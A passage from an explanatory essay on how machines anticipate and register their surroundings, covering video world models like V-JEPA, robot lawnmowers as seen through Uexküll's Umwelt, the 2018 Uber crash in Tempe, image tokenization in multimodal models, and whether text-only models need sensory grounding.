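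In a machine, researchers can at least check whether some component calculates the expected input before it arrives. The video models and world models discussed below have such a component. Di Paolo's simulated robot had none, yet it recovered after he swapped its light sensors. Predicting input is therefore only one way to cope with changes in it.

### Predicted motion in a still picture

*Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2018) was an early test that compared a predictive network's mistakes with people's. It used PredNet, which predicts the next frame of a video. Each layer of PredNet makes its own prediction and passes only the error to the layer above. The researchers trained it on about five hours of video from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps.

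They then tested it on the rotating snakes, a still picture by Akiyoshi Kitaoka in which rings of coloured segments seem to turn. The network received 20 identical copies of the picture and predicted the next frames. After training on about 400,000 frames, it predicted frames in which the rings turned the way people see them turn. In a version with four rings, it predicted clockwise and anticlockwise motion in the right places. It predicted hardly any motion for control pictures with the same shapes and colours in a different arrangement, which people also see as still.

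In a 2022 follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, the same group (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues) reported that such networks clearly separated illusory images from others in a set of 1,500.

This is good evidence that learning to predict video can produce a humanlike error, but not that prediction causes the error in people. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, obtained the illusion from a fixed array of standard motion detectors whose responses level off at high values. Their model involves no learning or frame prediction. It also accounts for the weak illusory motion in the opposite direction that people see at certain shades of grey, so those shades would be a useful test for PredNet.

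### Testing video models with impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. Researchers have adapted this method, called violation of expectation, to video models. Much of the recent work uses V-JEPA, a series of models from Meta. V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers, and a predictor. The predictor learns to fill in the numbers for hidden parts of the video, so it does not have to predict every pixel.

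In a test, the predictor receives the earlier frames and outputs numbers for the later ones. Researchers compare these with the numbers the encoder produces from the actual later frames. If the predictor outputs 0.2 and 0.9 and the encoder produces 0.3 and 0.5, the differences are 0.1 and 0.4, so the average error, which researchers call "surprise", is 0.25. The model passes a trial if its surprise is greater for the impossible video than for a matching possible one, so a model that guessed would pass about 50 per cent of trials.

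Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA scored 98 per cent on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 per cent on GRASP and 62 per cent on InfLevel. A network that predicted pixels and two multimodal models did only slightly better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well on object permanence, the principle that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a screen. On GRASP, it did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions, solidity or colour constancy.

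The untrained networks are an important baseline because they sometimes beat chance. On GRASP's test of whether objects need support, they averaged 58 per cent, so the pictures must have contained some cue to the answer. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of earlier frames that gave each model its best score, so the results show each model's best performance rather than its performance with one fixed setting.

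V-JEPA's success did not carry over to a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer periods in which objects are out of sight. Each scene has four videos. For example, a ball rolls straight on or changes direction, with or without a brick in its path. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick. A model that merely finds changes of direction hard to predict will be right about the pair without the brick and wrong about the pair with it.

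| System | Accuracy on IntPhys | Accuracy on IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos, a video generator | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a multimodal model | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% |

The models' scores on IntPhys 2 are the best from several runs with different settings, so they probably overstate the models' ability. The multimodal models tested are also old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. V-JEPA's low score may partly reflect poor memory for hidden objects, since its predictor works with short stretches of video.

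*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that information about whether an event is possible appears about a third of the way through video models' layers and is strongest in the middle. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), probes trained to separate possible from impossible events scored between about 55 and 68 per cent on IntPhys 2. Probes of video generators did about as well as probes of models that only encode video.

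### What the prediction error measures

A high score would not show that the impossible event caused the model's prediction error. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compared V-JEPA's surprise frame by frame in possible and impossible versions of the same scene and found similar curves. Small random differences could therefore determine which version has the higher average surprise.

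Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, measured the model's prediction error only where and when the violation was visible, and compared the result with the usual average over the whole picture. They tested a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from infants' head cameras. The two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs of videos (28.7 per cent). In some cases, the model passed the usual test because of errors elsewhere in the picture, although its error at the violation favoured the wrong video. Agreement rose to about 89 per cent by the end of training, but it had been just as high before training began, so agreement between the measures is not a sign of understanding.

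*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) used a simple animation to separate motion from physics. A ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then either stopped at that height or kept falling.

| | Solid platform | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Ball stops | Possible | Impossible |
| Ball keeps falling | Impossible | Possible |

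On average, V-JEPA 2 had a higher error when the ball stopped, whether or not there was a platform. Its error was therefore higher for the impossible event over the opening, but for the possible event over the platform. When Hristov and colleagues used a single error cut-off to classify events as impossible, about 69 per cent of possible events were wrongly flagged, including all those with a platform.

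With a smaller V-JEPA 2 model, replacing a clip with repeated copies of one frame usually raised the error, even though nothing moved. Changing the colours throughout a clip lowered it.

These results count against using prediction error to detect impossible events, though the falling ball is only one kind of scene. People can be startled by events they know are possible, such as a balloon bursting. V-JEPA 2 may still anticipate what comes next, but more crudely than the early scores suggested. It may have learned that falling things usually keep falling without learning enough about platforms.

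### Models that take actions as input

V-JEPA in its basic form receives no information about what the camera's carrier does. An action-conditioned world model does: it takes the present picture and a possible action, and predicts the result. A robot can use it to plan:

1. The robot encodes its present camera image and a picture of the goal.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of movements.
3. The world model predicts where each sequence would lead.
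4. The robot begins the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, then usually plans again from the new image.

Meta reported in 2025 that V-JEPA 2 could support this kind of planning after further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories used it to pick up and place objects, although none of the recordings came from those laboratories.

Hristov and colleagues tested whether such models use the action. They gave three world models either the correct action or its reverse, while keeping the actual result fixed. Reversing the action is a software version of swapping the wires to a robot's wheels. It raised the prediction error in all three models, so they passed the test. But colour changes also raised their error, sometimes by more than a wrong action did, so a high error alone would not show that a robot's wires were crossed.

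### The traffic-light argument

In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that a system can learn how to change the world merely by learning to predict it. They imagine someone who sees coloured lights on a wall: green, yellow, red, then green again. The viewer can easily predict the sequence without knowing that it comes from a traffic light outside, or what would stop it. Their argument was about language models, but Rafiee and Sutton later applied it to video generators and added the case of a broken traffic light.

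The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone can learn to predict a sequence by watching it.
2. The same sequence could have different causes, such as a traffic light outside or a lamp on a timer.
3. What would change the sequence depends on its cause.
4. Therefore, being able to predict the sequence is not enough to know how to change it.

This much is convincing, but Goddu and colleagues also say that no amount of prediction from observations could supply the idea of making something happen. Yet they say people develop this idea by experiencing "our own and others' goal-directed actions". Recordings also show other people's actions, so the argument is incomplete without a further reason why a video model could not learn the idea from recordings.

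One might expect a machine to escape the problem by learning from its own actions, but this is not always enough. Suppose a cart sits on a track, and its controller always pushes it towards the centre with a force equal to its distance from the centre. At 4 metres to the right, it pushes with −4 and ends up at 2 metres. At 2 metres, it pushes with −2 and ends up at 1 metre. Two rules fit these results equally well:

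- The new position is the old position plus half the push.
- The cart always moves halfway to the centre, and the push has no effect.

More data of the same kind will never show which rule is correct, even though the cart made every push itself. To find out, someone could put the cart back at 4 metres and push with +4. The first rule predicts that it will end up at 6 metres, and the second predicts 2 metres.

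Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Actions from One State*, prove a general version of this point and apply it to world models. Training data usually contain one action for each situation, but a planner has to compare several. On three simulated tasks, a model trained only on recorded behaviour predicted the difference an action would make no better than a constant guess. Wu and colleagues then restored the simulator to earlier states, tried a second action from each, and trained the model to match the difference between the two results.

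The extra trials made up about 0.5 per cent of the data. They made it possible to read the effects of actions from the model's predictions and, combined with another change to the training, raised its planning success by up to 14 per cent. In a world where actions worked differently in different hidden zones, adding 1,024 pairs of trials helped more than adding 1.2 million steps of ordinary behaviour.

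This finding and Hristov's can both be true, even though one of the models that responded to reversed actions was LeWorldModel, on which Wu and colleagues built theirs. A model can do better with the right action than with its reverse and still predict poorly how much difference an action makes. Such a model can also plan with some success, as LeWorldModel did before the extra training.

Wu's results support Goddu and colleagues on the main point, because interventions supplied something that passive prediction did not. The results do not support the stronger view that the learner must act from its own needs, since a program chose the second action and the model had no stake in the outcome. The improvement came from varying the action while keeping the situation the same. A physical robot cannot return to exactly the same situation, but it can vary its movements in similar ones, as reinforcement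 learning agents often do when they explore.

### Predictions that bear on the system

The following table applies the three kinds of anticipation to current systems.

| System | What comes next | What comes next if I move | What comes next that bears on me |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video generator | Yes, with many errors about physics | No, unless it takes actions as input | No |
| V-JEPA without actions | Yes, but its error is a poor guide to what is impossible | No | No |
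| Action-conditioned world model | Yes | Yes, where its training data varied the actions enough | No |
| Robot that plans with a world model | Yes | Yes, and it uses the predictions to choose movements | Only in relation to a goal, usually one people gave it |

Some video generators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, respond to a user's key presses. They predict what will follow if the user moves, but they have no position in the scene themselves and nothing to gain by moving.

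In planning, a predicted result counts as good or bad depending on how well it matches a picture of the goal, whereas a video generator's output counts as neither. But people usually choose that picture, just as they write a reinforcement learning agent's reward.

Predictive processing might seem to give a system its own standard, since the system tries to reduce every prediction error. Critics object that a creature that only wanted to avoid errors should sit in a dark, silent room, where its input would be easy to predict. Defenders answer that animals also have built-in predictions about their own bodies, such as that they will be fed and warm, so a hungry animal in a dark room would soon face large errors.

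An engineer could give a robot a similar prediction, such as that its battery will stay above half charge. The robot would then leave the dark room to recharge, and with a good world model it could predict that it would run out of power before reaching the dock. That forecast would be about the robot itself and would be correct or incorrect whether or not anybody read it. But the engineer could equally have made the robot "predict" an empty battery. It would then have stayed where it was until it stopped, with no lasting harm.

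## What machines in use show about their sensory worlds

Robot lawnmowers follow a rule to return to the dock when their battery runs low. In *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, Soma and Herstad used one, which its owners called Roberto, to see how well Uexküll's way of describing the tick suits a machine in an ordinary garden.

### A lawnmower's garden

The mower's owners had laid one wire around the edge of the lawn and another leading to the charging station. Nearly everything the mower responds to comes from these wires and a few built-in sensors.

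| What the mower registers | When it makes a difference | What the mower does |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary wire | When the mower reaches it | Overshoots by a few centimetres and turns |
| Guide wire | Only on the way to or from the charger | Follows it |
| Collision | Whenever it hits something solid | Stops, turns and drives off another way |
| Lifting | When someone picks it up | Stops its blades |
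| Charge and time of day | When charge is low or the working day ends | Heads for the charger |

The guide wire shows that a list of the mower's sensors is not enough to describe its sensory world. The wire lies in the lawn all day, but the mower does not respond to it while mowing. Uexküll thought an object's "tone" could change with an animal's mood, and Soma and Herstad treat the wire in much the same way, as an object that exists for the mower only at certain times. Ay and Löhr's definition of the Umwelt would probably include the wire all day, because the mower's sensor could detect it at any time.

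The mower registers a tree, a garden chair and a wall in the same way, as a collision. Apples that fall on the lawn in late summer are too small to trigger the collision sensor, so the mower drives over them until one jams its blades and it switches off. It also gets stuck on a slope that is too steep for it when the grass is wet. Soma and Herstad contrast this with Uexküll's principle that every animal fits its own world completely. The principle overstates how well animals fit, since moths circle lamps and the tick in Uexküll's own example drinks any warm liquid. The mower fits a bare, dry lawn quite well, so the difference between it and an animal may be one of degree.

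Roberto's owner, the informatics researcher Guri Verne, describes in *Investigating inseparability, agency and becoming* (2017) a machine that turned at random whenever it met the wire or an obstacle. She still called it "he", and sometimes felt that it was the master and she was the slave. She checked the lawn for apples before work, after work and, if possible, before bed. She and her husband had a tree stump removed so that it could climb the slope more easily, and she began to wonder whether to remove some stone steps she had once found charming.

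Other people's impressions varied. A columnist in Observant's *Autonomous robots* (2018) compared a different mower, bouncing between the edges of a small garden, to a drunken sailor. Soma (2020), in *Help, There’s a Single Celled Giant in My Back Yard!*, asked how a mower can appear to be "something it is not, doing things it isn't doing". In the thesis *Does a Robot Lawnmower Know Anything About Grass?*, Soma points to people's inclination to find meaning in others' movements. If random turning can look either purposeful or drunk, its appearance is poor evidence of what the mower registers.

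### What the Umwelt description adds

Before buying the mower, Verne had the advertising's advice to use it in a flat, square garden with few obstacles and no slope above 20 per cent. She also visited neighbours who owned one, but she still found it hard to foresee what the mower would require. It could cut a hose or damage its blades on a spade, and the family switched it off while Verne's daughter tried out tents, in case it cut them or their ropes. An Umwelt description might have helped, because it sets out what the mower can detect and, from that, which parts of the garden it cannot. But Soma and Herstad wrote theirs after the apples had jammed the blades, and an engineer who knew how the collision sensor worked could have predicted the same problem. A fairer test would give some new owners the technical description and others the Umwelt description, and ask both groups what would go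 wrong in an unfamiliar garden.

Soma and Herstad say that they use words such as "perceive" only as metaphors and that robots are not subjects, but some of their description is literally true or false. For example, they claim that the guide wire affects the mower only on certain journeys. Someone could check this by moving the wire, first while the mower was cutting grass and then while it was returning to charge. They also imagine how "overwhelming" a collision must be in a world that is otherwise empty. The mower stops and turns when it hits something, but nothing in its behaviour or design suggests that the collision overwhelms it.

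Under a much broader definition, the word "Umwelt" would apply to machines literally. In an essay on Umwelten in machines, Murdeshwar describes Tessa Leach's view that an object's Umwelt includes every impression its environment makes on it. A rock that knocks a tick off a branch would then belong to the tick's Umwelt, even though the tick cannot perceive rocks, and an apple caught in the mower's blades would belong to the mower's. This definition makes the claim that machines have an Umwelt easy to defend but uninformative, because it loses the useful part of Soma and Herstad's description, the distinction between a chair, which the mower can register as a collision, and an apple, which only stops it.

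The narrower use helps with other household machines. According to an analysis for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, some robot vacuum cleaners detect dirt by the sound of particles, so spilt sand will count as dirt and a dried smear of jam probably won't. Newer mowers also have cameras. In Elektronikkbransjen's *Camera and AI in the Robot Mowers*, a representative of the manufacturer Gardena claims that its latest models can detect flower beds, toys and pets. If they can, they no longer register a toy only as a collision. But by the life-task argument, mowing would still be the owner's task, not the mower's.

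### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its automated driving system had registered. The system used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. None of them reported a fault, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

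The system sorted each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted where the object would go, using its past positions and a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was to continue along its lane. The system assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
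|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternated between vehicle and unknown | Alternated between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

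The main problem was that each time the classification changed between rows, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Suppose a tracker records a woman at 0, 0.7 and 1.4 metres from the kerb, at half-second intervals. She is walking at 1.4 metres a second, so in another 2.5 seconds she will be 4.9 metres from the kerb. If the tracker keeps only the last position, it can't calculate her speed or distinguish her from a stationary object.

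People do not usually lose track of a thing when they change their minds about what it is. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Anne Treisman proposed that the mind keeps a temporary "object file" for each thing a person is following. Someone watching a speck in the sky may take it first for a bird and then for a plane, but still sees one thing getting closer. Uber's system did not keep track of objects this way, because an object's continuity depended on its label. It resembled Husserl's listener without retention, who would hear separate notes and no melody. The system did anticipate movement, but it based its predictions on what vehicles and bicycles normally do. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted the woman's crossing only by continuously tracking her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

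Changes other than better perception might also have saved her. When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it was designed to hold off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and then to brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that simpler system avoided her in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The person responsible for supervising the car was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

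Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This suggests that ordinary engineering could supply the missing organisation, but Uber had changed several things at once, so the simulation cannot show how much the retained history contributed.

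### Driving systems since Tempe

Newer systems depend less on a single label. In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo described a network that combines camera, lidar and radar input over time. It passes on learned lists of numbers as well as named objects, so later stages can use information the names leave out. A second network, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire.

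In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. This is the company's own account, and the circumstances differed greatly from those in Tempe, but it describes a system that responded to a person entering the road without first tracking them for several seconds. Waymo's cars have also had a problem equivalent to Roberto's apples. In 2025, the company recalled the software in about 1,200 of them because some had driven into gates, chains and similar barriers.

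Accidents give a biased picture of what a machine can sense. One crash shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Uber's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk. Data from those trips might show whether the system often lost track of pedestrians without hitting them, or whether the bicycle made this case exceptional. The logs also contain only what engineers decided to record. They show much more about how the system's label for the woman changed than about which features of her image caused the changes.

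### From patches to tokens

Multimodal models fit pictures into a system built for text. A program splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model represents each token as a list of numbers. The model also converts patches of a picture into lists of the same length and places them in the same sequence. Qwen3-VL, which Alibaba released in 2025, cuts a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges each block of four into one token. A picture of 1,280 by 960 pixels becomes 80 × 60 = 4,800 patches and then 1,200 tokens.

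Each of these tokens covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If two circles are 2 pixels apart, the gap between them has to be recorded as a small difference in one or two lists of numbers. In 2024, Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four models on questions such as whether two circles overlapped and how often two lines crossed. The models averaged 58 per cent accuracy, but did almost perfectly when the shapes were well apart. Probes showed that the output of image encoders contained enough information for the correct answers, so the later language stage was failing to use it. Ostrovsky's newly sighted patients also had difficulty with overlap, though the cause may be quite different.

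A model's learned expectations can also override what is in the picture. An Vo and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models counted correctly only about 17 per cent of the time when a familiar thing had an unusual number of parts, such as a dog with an extra leg or a striped logo with an extra stripe. The models tended to give the usual number. People make this kind of mistake too, but few would miss the extra leg if asked to count.

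The *BabyVision* benchmark, published in January 2026, consists of visual tasks that require little language. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent for adults. Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores do not measure current ability, but the kinds of mistake, together with the illusion tests, suggest that a model's correct description of a picture can depend partly on what such pictures usually contain.

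### Does zooming count as looking?

Some models can now crop or enlarge a picture while working on an answer. OpenAI introduced this in its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, and reported that o3 scored 95.7 per cent on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Google added a similar ability in January 2026 to Gemini 3 Flash, which writes code to inspect and mark up a picture.

Suppose a street photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is shrunk to 1,000 by 750 to fit a model's input limit. A house number 80 pixels wide becomes 20 pixels wide, which is narrower than one of Qwen's tokens. If the model then requests a crop of 1,000 by 750 pixels from the original that includes the house number, the number is 80 pixels wide again and spans about three tokens, so the model gets information that its first input had lost.

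Requesting crops of a photograph has some of the structure that O'Regan and Noë require, because the model's actions change its input in a regular way. Moving the crop to the left, for example, shifts everything in it to the right. The model also resembles Gibson's perceptual systems, which seek out information. But the camera captured everything in the photograph before the model made its first request, so no crop can show the far side of a parked van, or whether the door behind the van has opened since the photograph was taken. A robot can find out both by moving its camera. A model can also find out by asking a person for another photograph, although the person then moves the camera.

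*CodeV* (2025) reports that models trained to inspect pictures sometimes crop irrelevant areas, or ignore the crop, and still guess the right answer. One way to check whether a model uses its crops would be to return a crop from the wrong part of the picture. A model that was exploring the picture should detect the mismatch and try again, whereas one that had already settled on an answer might carry on regardless. On the sensorimotor view, a model that passed this test would be sensing actively, within the limits of a fixed photograph. Enactivists would still object that nothing is at stake for the model in finding the house number.

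### Models that receive only text

Some language models receive no images or sound. Critics often conclude that these models cannot think or mean anything, because their words have no connection with the things they refer to. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, traces the modern form of this objection to Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how symbols in a machine come to mean anything. Harnad and others argued that the word "red" has to be grounded in seeing the color.

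Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the objection in 2020 with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages from their patterns alone. When a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. Current models give sensible advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them. Bender and Koller could reply that useful advice does not show understanding, but they would then need another test for understanding.

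Chalmers does not claim that language models think. He argues only that a lack of senses would not rule it out:

1. One can conceive of a being that has no senses or mental imagery and thinks only about arithmetic.
2. What seems conceivable is possible, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.
3. Theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or action do not supply such a reason, because the evidence suggests only that some thought depends on them.
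4. Therefore, thinking does not require sensing.

A proponent of embodied cognition can dispute the first step, because children learn "two" by handling pairs of things, and it is not obvious what would make a state of a being without senses a thought about two. Chalmers admits that his arguments are quick and that researchers might yet discover some hidden feature of thought that requires sensing. He also accepts that a thinker with language but no other senses could not fully grasp "red", or perhaps "walking", though it could think about Barack Obama, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him.

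The evidence on colour is consistent with both views. Chalmers reports work by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text related colours to one another in nearly the same way as multimodal models did. People blind from birth also learn a good deal about colour from conversation, though they have other senses to build on. A system can evidently learn from text that orange lies between red and yellow. Defenders of embodiment can accept this and reply that such knowledge still leaves out what colours look like.

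Whether text counts as sensory input depends on what a sense is. Chalmers distinguishes three features of sensing, which are input from outside, rich sensory experience, and a picture-like or analogue form of representation. For his argument, he counts anything with at least one of them as sensing, so text input qualifies. But the first feature requires little more than registering something, which a thermometer also does. He doubts that image files have the third, since they are digital. Being digital doesn't seem enough to rule them out, because neighbouring numbers in an image file stand for neighbouring points in the scene, whereas the letters of "red" are not arranged like anything red.

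Tokens are stimuli in the minimal sense that they reliably change what a model does. Many also describe what some other creature sensed. "The kitchen smelled of smoke" reports an experience that a person selected and put into words. But a line of a proof and most computer code describe nobody's stimuli. The form of a token can't determine whether receiving it counts as sensing, because the same token can arrive in quite different ways.

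Suppose a text-only model controls the heating in a house. Every minute, a program connected to a thermometer sends it a line such as "living room 17". The number depends on the room much as a nerve signal depends on the skin, without anyone having to describe the room. If the model turns on the heating, later lines will read 18 and then 19, so its actions also change its input. If the same line came from a novel, the model could do nothing to warm the room. With the thermometer, the model registers temperature through text and can learn how its actions change that temperature, although a cold room is a problem for the householder and not for the model.
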